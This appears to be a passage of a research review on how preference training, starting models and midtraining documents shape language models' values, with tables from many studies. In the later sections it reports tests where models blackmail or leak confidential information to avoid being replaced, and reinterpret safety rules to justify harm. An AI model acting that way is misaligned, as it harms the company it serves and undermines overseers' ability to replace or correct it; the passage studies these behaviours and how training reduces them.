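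They did vary β, and with PPO a larger β held the policy closer to the reference model, as usual. For DPO they describe the reverse, with smaller values that "increase adherence" to the reference and larger ones that permit stronger updates. This contradicts the formula for the optimal policy, under which a smaller β allows a larger departure from the reference. A short run need not follow the formula, because the DPO gradient is at first proportional to β, so a larger β can speed up the early steps. But these runs used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

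In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions where the label always favoured one side of a cultural value, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. As usual, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the favoured side more dominant, both in DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and in reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1. (Their β is the inverse of the usual quantity, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The Llama result is also evidence that a KL-penalised reward objective can shift a model's stance a long way. Unlike with PPO in *Value Drifts*, the researchers calculated the objective exactly over two answer options, without sampling responses.

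### Opinion mixtures and the order of stages

Liu, Xu and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison they kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, 460 in all. They generated 25 rewordings of half the questions for training and kept the other half for testing.

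The researchers built eleven training sets. In each set, a proportion p of the labels matched the first group's answer and the rest matched the second group's, with p running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The label is the answer to imitate in SFT, the chosen response in DPO, and the answer that earns a reward in GRPO.

If a trained model gives the first group's answer to n₁ questions and the second group's to n₂, its agreement score is

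Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

and its amplification score is

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5

Suppose 70 per cent of the labels are Democratic answers and the model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions out of 100 and the Republican answer to the other 15. Its agreement score is 0.85 and its amplification is 15 points. Average amplification over the eight unequal mixtures from 10 to 90 per cent can't exceed 25 points. A model that split its answers evenly for every mixture would average −25 points.

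The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B along five paths, each starting with SFT. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so most models entered the last stage without a strong preference. The amplification figures below are averages over the three models and the three group comparisons. The last column shows how much the agreement score typically varied between seeds (standard deviation, in points), as a range across the three models.

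| Path | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, other questions | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| SFT → DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| SFT → GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | 2.5 to 6.4 |
| SFT → DPO → GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| SFT → GRPO → DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The last two paths use the same methods in opposite orders, and amplification was about three times as high when DPO came last. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves the model very confident in its answers. When GRPO then samples eight responses, nearly all select the same option and earn similar rewards, so GRPO has little to learn from. DPO does not depend on samples, so it can still change the model a lot after GRPO. The order had little effect on questions outside the training set, where all five paths shifted the models towards the majority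 of the labels but by less than the mixture itself.

The researchers repeated all five paths on the party questions with two more seeds, and the overall pattern held. The 12-point gap between SFT → DPO and SFT → DPO → GRPO is too large to be due to the seed, but some smaller gaps could be. One is the gap in the Llama model's amplification on the party questions, which was 13.8 after SFT alone and 11.4 after SFT and GRPO.

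The scoring also contributes to the amplification, because it counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels on every question favour the Democratic answer. A model that fits them perfectly under SFT gives that answer a probability of 0.6, so it is always the most probable answer and the agreement score is 1. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference policy, the best fit under DPO favours the same answer by about 58 to 1. GRPO ran without a KL penalty here, so its average reward is highest when the model always gives the majority answer. All three objectives therefore lead to the maximum amplification if training reaches the optimum, and the lower scores after GRPO suggest that it stopped further from its optimum. When the researchers scored the full distribution of answers instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all after SFT alone. They acknowledge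 that the ranking of the paths can depend on the choice of score.

### Undoing an existing preference

A developer may also inherit a model that already leans one way. To study this, Liu, Xu and colleagues used SFT to produce eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further along every path. They looked for a final mixture that would bring the model back to an agreement score of 0.5.

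A second round of SFT always restored balance, with a final mixture between 40 and 60 per cent whatever the starting preference. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and those with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of labels favouring the opposite side. When only DPO or only GRPO followed SFT, at most two of the 11 starting models could not be balanced with any mixture. Failure was more common when both were used. No mixture worked for 4 of the 11 starting models with Llama, 5 with Qwen and 8 with OLMo when GRPO came last, and for 3, 7 and 0 respectively when DPO came last. Which order preserves more of the old preference therefore depends on the model.

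SFT used a learning rate forty times that of DPO and GRPO, which could account for much of its success. GRPO also cannot reinforce the opposing group's answer if the model almost never samples it.

Two models with the same measured preference can also differ in how easily that preference is reversed. The researchers told models with an agreement score above 0.6 after two stages to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 per cent of the questions they had answered with the Democrats. Those that had first leaned Democratic switched on 14 per cent, and those that had first leaned Republican switched on only 2 per cent. But when the researchers halved the change that the final stage had made to the weights, the models that had first leaned Republican switched on 59 per cent, and those that had first leaned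 Democratic switched on 1 per cent.

### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

Both of these projects used small models and short training runs. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind in 2026, provides one comparison on widely used models. The team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied SFT with Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning and other stages of training. The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 user prompts. The scores were "remarkably similar", and the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of the safety-relevant properties.

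The team was surprised by the result and does not claim that it holds for other model families, or even for future versions of Gemini. The comparison also does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT. One reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may have been weak, in which case a stronger version might have changed more.

A follow-up by Google DeepMind complicates the idea that SFT is the cause. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied the source of the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model showed two traits of the Gemini family, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits mostly disappeared when the team used the dataset's original responses, which other models had written. SFT can thus pass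 on what the teacher model learned in its own training, including from reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues found a weaker form of this when they trained small models only on their opinionated models' answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. The small models' agreement scores moved apart by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points, in the direction of their teachers' scores, which were 63 points apart.

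When the Gemini team removed the 5 to 10 per cent of prompts most closely tied to a trait, the trait remained. It disappeared when they kept those prompts and replaced the responses with Olmo's. One explanation they list is underspecification: if the SFT data don't establish how to behave in the test, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, and deleting examples still leaves the behaviour unspecified.

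### Equal data and equal fit

Few of these comparisons use models that fit the preference data equally well, as a test of underspecification requires. Bhatia and colleagues gave each method the same pairs but do not report how often the finished policies rank held-out pairs correctly. PPO's policies may have fitted the labels as well as DPO's while remaining neutral, or they may have barely learned the labels. In the OpinionQA experiments, agreement on the covered questions is nearly a measure of fit, so the paths differ in fit almost by definition. The test with models that all ended up leaning Democratic comes closest to comparing models with equal fit, though it grouped together scores anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The Gemini comparison holds neither the data nor the fit equal, since the released models had been trained on more data.

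A better design would train each method to the same held-out accuracy before comparing stances, and repeat this over a range of learning rates and values of β. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) shows that part of this is feasible at scale. It compares 51 algorithms with the model family, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule fixed, so that only the loss varies. But it measures performance rather than values, and a schedule that suits one loss may work poorly for another.

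### Stances on survey questions

A stance on a survey question is also a narrow measure of a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, a refusal and a carefully balanced answer both count as neutral. When the researchers listed the OpinionQA answer options in reverse order, the measured preference reversed in most cases. The models seem to have learned partly which option number to pick, not only which opinion to favour. Instruction-tuned models without the opinion training were also sensitive to option order.

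In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training made models worse at taking the other side when prompted to, and often left them unable to recognise which answer belonged to that side. Some models still argued for that side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the stance they took by default. Two models with the same stance on a survey may therefore differ in whether they can represent other stances.

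## How the starting model shapes what it learns from the same preferences

Training on the same pairs, with the same loss and settings, can produce different values if it starts from different models. The two-feature example, with weight w₁ on honesty and w₂ on agreeableness, is simple enough to follow step by step. Annotators prefer the response that leads by 1 on both features 80 per cent of the time, so the average loss is

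L = −0.8 log σ(w₁ + w₂) − 0.2 log σ(−w₁ − w₂)

and its slope is the same for both weights:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = σ(w₁ + w₂) − 0.8

Each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to w₁ as to w₂, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value throughout. The steps shrink toward zero as w₁ + w₂ approaches its best fit, 1.386.

| Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Final loss | Predicted preference for the honest response, conflict pair |
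|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.693, 0.693) | 0.500 | 50% |
| (1, 0) | (1.193, 0.193) | 0.500 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | (0.193, 1.193) | 0.500 | 27% |

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form of the argument for linear models. The gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent can't move the weights in a direction in which the inputs do not vary. When many sets of weights fit the data exactly and training converges to one of them, it converges to the one nearest the starting point. Changing the step size or computing the gradient on random batches does not affect this result.

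That result covers losses with a finite minimum, such as squared error. When the labels are unanimous, the Bradley-Terry loss has no finite minimum, and the weights grow forever in a direction that the data determine. In the example, the starting weights still matter. Both weights grow and their ratio approaches 1, but the difference between them keeps its initial value, and that difference alone decides the conflict pair.

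The optimiser also affects the result. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, would slowly remove the difference. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. If one response in each pair scored 2 points higher on honesty and 1 point higher on agreeableness, a model trained from (0, 0) would end up favouring honesty in the conflict case 57 per cent of the time with gradient descent and 50 per cent with Adam.

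### From two weights to a neural network

A reward model usually gets a new output layer, so it has no initial w₁ and w₂ to preserve. The starting model can still influence the result through its features. Suppose the output weights start at zero, but the model represents honesty twice as strongly as agreeableness. The output weight for honesty then grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the reward, so w₁ rises four times as fast as w₂. Training ends at w₁ = 1.109 and w₂ = 0.277, and the model favours honesty 70 per cent of the time in the conflict case. If it instead represented agreeableness twice as strongly as honesty, it would favour honesty 30 per cent of the time.

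In a deep network, a small training step on example A changes the output for example B by an amount that depends on the inner product of the two examples' gradients, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning and interprets the kernel as the model's measure of similarity between examples. In the first version of the two-feature example, the kernel between a training pair and the conflict pair is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so training does not affect the conflict. If the model represents honesty twice as strongly, the kernel is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and every step that favours the leading response also favours honesty over agreeableness.

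If the kernel stayed fixed during training, the network would behave like a linear model and the argument about the nearest solution would apply. Some evidence suggests that language models come close to this. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changes the kernel's size but hardly its direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. The paper interprets this to mean that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains nearly linear behaviour by adding a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their original values.

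Larger changes during training let a network alter its features, and the starting model may then matter less or differently. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse networks in which each feature's weight is the product of two trainable numbers, one in each layer. Before fine-tuning, they reset the network so that its output is zero, much as a new output layer does in a reward model. The solution can still depend on pretraining, because features that were useful in pretraining have larger first-layer weights and are easier to use again. This dependence disappears if the initial weights before pretraining, or the new output weights, are large enough. The same settings also affected generalisation in image classifiers and in small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The theory doesn't establish how strongly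 the starting model affects preference training in a large language model, so experiments are needed to find out.

### The words that reward models prefer

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for inherited biases in ten leading open reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Four of them started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. The paper uses exhaustive token search, which treats every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranks the tokens by reward. In earlier work on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one that started from Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one that started from Llama to variants of "Freedom".

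To measure the difference across all ten models, the researchers used a dictionary psychologists compiled for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The researchers scored nouns from the dictionary on 54 wordings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

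On the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, so the models were not just favouring certain words whatever the question. The groups differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43), which is conventionally a medium effect.

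The Llama models leaned toward agency only relative to the Gemma models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. The Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama models did on the positive questions, but only the difference for care reversed on the negative questions.

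The language models from which these reward models started show the same split. Christian and colleagues ranked the nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers, and found the agency and communion leanings in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also compared models token by token with the score

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the token's probabilities under a Gemma and a Llama model. The difference in logarithms is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the implicit reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama one. The weighting removes tokens that neither model would produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

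Single-word answers are a limited measure of values. Preference datasets probably contain few of them, so the labels don't determine their rewards and the starting model should matter most. The leaning could be much weaker in the scores for ordinary replies. There is less evidence from longer text. In earlier work, several of the same researchers searched for high-scoring responses of a few tokens and found similar patterns. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to complete responses written by their own base model, whichever preference data they learned from. However, that is a preference for familiar text, which need not involve values.

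### Controlled comparisons of starting models

Public reward models differ in their data and training recipes as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both used identical hyperparameters and the same 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset. The gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. As it narrowed, the Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and the Llama model's rose for words such as "families".

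These runs are good evidence that the starting model caused the difference. However, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, and full training might preserve less of the starting model. Both models had also already been through their developers' instruction tuning, so the runs alone do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction tuning.

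A reward model influences users only through the policy trained on it, which has a starting model of its own. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured policies directly, on a trade-off much like the one between honesty and agreeableness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The tested model learns how many stars the expert would really give it and chooses the expert's reply from eight options, four descriptions and their negations. The researchers then fitted a model from cognitive science that explains such choices by a weighted sum:

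U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf measures how well the reply conveys the expert's opinion, and U_soc measures how pleasant it is to hear. U_pre measures how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the expert wants to project. The parameter φ represents that balance, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO or PPO, in all eight combinations. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than HH-RLHF did. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama and less on the impression the speaker gives.

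The parameter φ was an exception. Under PPO it ended near 0.7 for both models and both datasets, whereas under DPO it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The PPO results may agree because all the runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which was trained on parts of both datasets. ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, started from Llama 3. Two starting models can therefore influence a Qwen policy trained against ArmoRM, its own and the reward model's.

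### Cognitive biases after swapping the instruction data

Swapping datasets between models compares the two influences more directly. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using instruction data rather than preferences and measuring cognitive biases rather than values. One such bias is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment described as having "90% survival" to the same treatment described as having "10% mortality". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its usual instruction dataset and on the other's, with three seeds per combination, then scored every resulting model on each of 32 biases.

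Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar bias scores than models that shared an instruction dataset, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause of the biases. The silhouette score measures this kind of grouping, and is 1 when groups are compact and far apart and around 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets also grouped mainly by pretrained model.

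OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these three factors. Even two pretraining runs that differ only in random seed may produce models that later behave differently.

Starting models also have much in common. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families towards 49 values, one value at a time. For each of 66 values, they computed the average difference in a model's internal activations between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it. They then measured how similar these differences were for each pair of values. These similarities correlated at 0.84 on average across base models and training methods. The correlation was 0.90 between the smaller Olmo and Qwen models prepared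 for DPO.

The similarities also helped predict how training on one value changed a model's adherence to another, with a correlation of about 0.45. Base models may therefore have quite similar associations between values but differ in how much weight they give each one. In the two-feature example, these models would have similar kernels but different initial weights.

### Models that match before preference training

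Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that choosing starting models that behave alike in tests may not be enough to avoid these differences. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematical text or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and included unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

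After SFT, the web and safety branches differed by about one point on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The web branch refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2 per cent. DPO on UltraFeedback, which targets general helpfulness, then reduced refusal in both branches by different amounts. The table gives the drop in refusal in percentage points, averaged over three seeds, and includes a model that went straight from the checkpoint to SFT.

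| Test of harmful requests | No extra pretraining | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The same thing happened when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO and trained on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned to solve about 59 per cent of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

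The content of the text and the order of training both mattered. Text about norms and the governance of AI models contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety text's effect probably didn't come from imitation of those phrases. In another test, two branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. The branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench, while the one trained on it first lost 12.7. Other researchers deliberately train models on documents before fine-tuning to shape the values the models later learn.

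DPO changed the weights of the two main branches by almost exactly the same amount, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism. One possibility, consistent with the earlier derivation, is that two models can give the same answers but represent the relevant features with different strengths, so the same update has different effects on their answers to prompts outside the data.

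The branches also fitted the preferences about equally well, as a test of underspecification requires, but neither did better than guessing. They ranked 49.3 and 50.0 per cent of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the same short training run had different side effects on the two branches, but it is weaker evidence about models that have learned the preferences well.

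The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. Tests of sycophancy and other values showed no difference that remained when the scoring method changed, so the result concerns refusal, not values in general. The protection shrank as the extra text became a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when its 500 million tokens made up about 1 per cent of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1 per cent (with wide variation between seeds), and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion tokens.

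### Whether enough preference data erases the start

Enough preference training can remove the starting model's influence, but only on differences that at least some pairs test. Suppose that 1 per cent of the pairs in the two-feature example set honesty against agreeableness. The data then determine w₁ − w₂ as well as w₁ + w₂, and with enough training every starting point leads to the same reward. But for an equal error in the predicted preference, training changes the difference only about a hundredth as fast as the sum. A run that stops once the loss has levelled off may therefore leave most of the initial difference in place.

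Christian and colleagues tested the objection by training reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed as the number of pairs grew, and the researchers estimate that removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs made little difference. The results support the objection, at least for these two small models and two dimensions of value.

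Reward models trained from a third starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, did not follow the pattern. They leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap between them and the Llama models did not shrink during training on Skywork and may have grown, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory and say that more data might still close the gap.

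A large gap also remained between public Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models kept the original language-model output layer, and their training included a term that preserved their ability to generate text. That term probably also preserved the base models' leanings, so the same number of pairs might still close the gap under ordinary training. The result does show that the number of pairs alone doesn't determine how much of those leanings remains.

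Which pairs are chosen may matter as much as how many, and the best choice depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how individual pairs affect performance on validation data and found that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. A dataset that corrects Gemma's lean towards communion could therefore be a poor choice for Llama, and a developer who changes the base model can't assume that the same preference data will produce the same values.

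## Documents read before fine-tuning and the values learned from the same examples

Reward models inherit unintended leanings from Gemma and Llama. A developer can also try to choose the leanings a model has when fine-tuning starts, by training it on documents about the values it should have. This happens in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model learns to predict the text of reports, blog posts and emails instead of replies to a user.

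Suppose the company in the example of the fiancé's debts wrote documents explaining that its model values candour but keeps its promises, and then trained the model on its usual examples of candour. Those examples still wouldn't contain a broken promise, but the company would hope that the documents determine how the model generalises from the examples.

### Model Spec Midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) starts with a Model Spec, a text in which a developer sets out how a model should behave, and generates varied documents that discuss what the spec requires and why. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to split the spec into separate facts or values and generate many documents about each, varying the document type, scenario and framing. The model trains on these documents before going through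 SFT on conversations that show the intended behaviour.

The method's main test used chat transcripts in which the assistant stated preferences about a deliberately trivial subject, cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A model could fit these transcripts by valuing whatever is affordable, by valuing whatever is American, or by learning only some facts about cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by pro-American values. They trained one copy of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and a second copy on documents about the other, then fine-tuned both on the same transcripts.

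The two models then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first consistently preferred the more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers took models that had read the same documents and fine-tuned them on general instructions, without the cheese transcripts. These models showed the intended value less strongly. The results are averages over four seeds.

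### Whether the documents change what the examples teach

The control leaves one question open. The cheese transcripts might push any model a little towards affordability, in which case documents and transcripts together would do more than documents alone even if neither affected the other. To check, Baines and colleagues calculated an interaction. If T is the rate at which a model expresses the value, the interaction is

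T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50 per cent of the time with no extra training, 55 per cent after the cheese transcripts and 65 per cent after the documents. If it reaches 70 per cent after both, the interaction is zero, because the documents add 15 points with or without the transcripts. If it reaches 85 per cent, the interaction is 15 points.

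Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, on six models with one seed each. The table gives the interactions in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability documents | Pro-American documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0* |
| Gemma | +11.5* | +4.3* |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2* |
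| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +19.9* | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4* | +6.2* |

The effect exists in some models but is small and inconsistent. Llama had the largest interaction for pro-American values and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the reverse. Baines and colleagues found stronger evidence that the documents changed values directly. OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo models that had read the pro-American documents leaned further toward pro-American values without the cheese transcripts than with them.

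The two-feature example shows both effects. If a model's initial weights favour honesty, honesty's lead stays the same throughout training, so the examples contribute nothing to it. If the weights start at zero but the model represents honesty more strongly, honesty gains its lead only through learning from the examples. In both cases, two models can end up with different values after identical fine-tuning, but only a difference in representation changes what a model learns from the examples.

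### Demonstrations instead of preference pairs

The cheese transcripts are demonstrations that the model learns to imitate. A sentence such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie" states a comparison, but SFT treats it like any other text, with no rejected response. As with preference data, the examples fit several values equally well. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that when several values fit the data, the starting model can determine which one the trained model learns. It does not measure how strong this effect would be under DPO or reinforcement learning.

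Baines and colleagues provide some evidence on reinforcement learning, using a task they designed to be ambiguous. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how little work they have had that year. In 8,192 demonstrations, both rules led to the same choice of crew. The researchers had first trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed one rule or the other. When the rules conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

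Reinforcement learning weakened this effect. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT on the ambiguous cases, but by only 8 points after GRPO on cases of the same kind. When allowed to reason first, the model often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. This may be because picking the lowest price is much easier to discover by trial and error than following a seven-clause charter, and both earned the same reward.

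The documents also lost much of their influence when a few demonstrations contradicted them. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with cases where the dispatcher passed over the charter's choice for a cheaper crew, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In the opposite experiment, the profit-trained model's choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 per cent. Baines and colleagues regard this as evidence that midtraining is brittle, and for a developer whose data contain mistakes it is. But with the 164 cases included, "choose the cheapest crew" fits every demonstration and "follow the charter" fits only 98 per cent, so a model that changes its rule is learning what the data show.

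The charter-trained models described and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the conflicting cases, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change.

### Agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent acts harmfully to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model handles a company's email, finds out that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations without tools.

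The table compares two instruction-tuned Qwen models under three conditions: before the intervention, after fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, and after training on documents followed by that fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results.

| Model | Measured by | Before | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
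| Qwen2.5-32B | Li and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents reduced misalignment a lot in Qwen2.5 but only a little in Qwen3, which had already improved a good deal from the conversations. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed between 10 and 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misalignment. But Li and colleagues found that with enough conversations containing reasoning, up to 80,000, Qwen3's rate came close to zero without the documents. These results are consistent with the documents mattering most where the examples don't determine how the model should behave.

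Contradictory examples weakened this result too. When Baines and colleagues reversed the behaviour in 2 per cent of the conversations, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6 to 31 per cent, still well below the 65 per cent of a model that had not read the documents. When they reversed it in 20 per cent of the conversations, the rate reached 67 per cent, the model's starting rate.

To find out what a spec should contain, Li and colleagues compared three based on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one divided each rule into many more specific ones. All three used the same amount of training data. Adding reasons and adding specific rules both reduced misalignment. Both also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20 per cent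 with the rules alone to 12 per cent with more specific rules and 2 per cent with reasons. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 per cent to 2 per cent with more specific rules and 0 per cent with reasons.

However, explaining a rule to a model does not ensure that the model will follow it. In a version of the dispatch experiment where every demonstration followed the charter, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations. GLM-4.5-Air had read documents covering all seven, but it followed the two missing clauses only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not read the documents. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two clauses instead of giving worked examples of them.

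### OpenAI's negative result

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI system one aligned and one misaligned action. For each of 2,671 of these questions, they generated thousands of documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faced a similar choice. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

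The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained from scratch, with these documents making up about 1 per cent of the text. Documents about good choices lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent on the questions used to create the documents, and from 40 to 6 per cent on other questions. The difference remained after SFT and then DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without. This is more direct evidence than the cheese experiment that such influence can last through preference training, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and a single seed.

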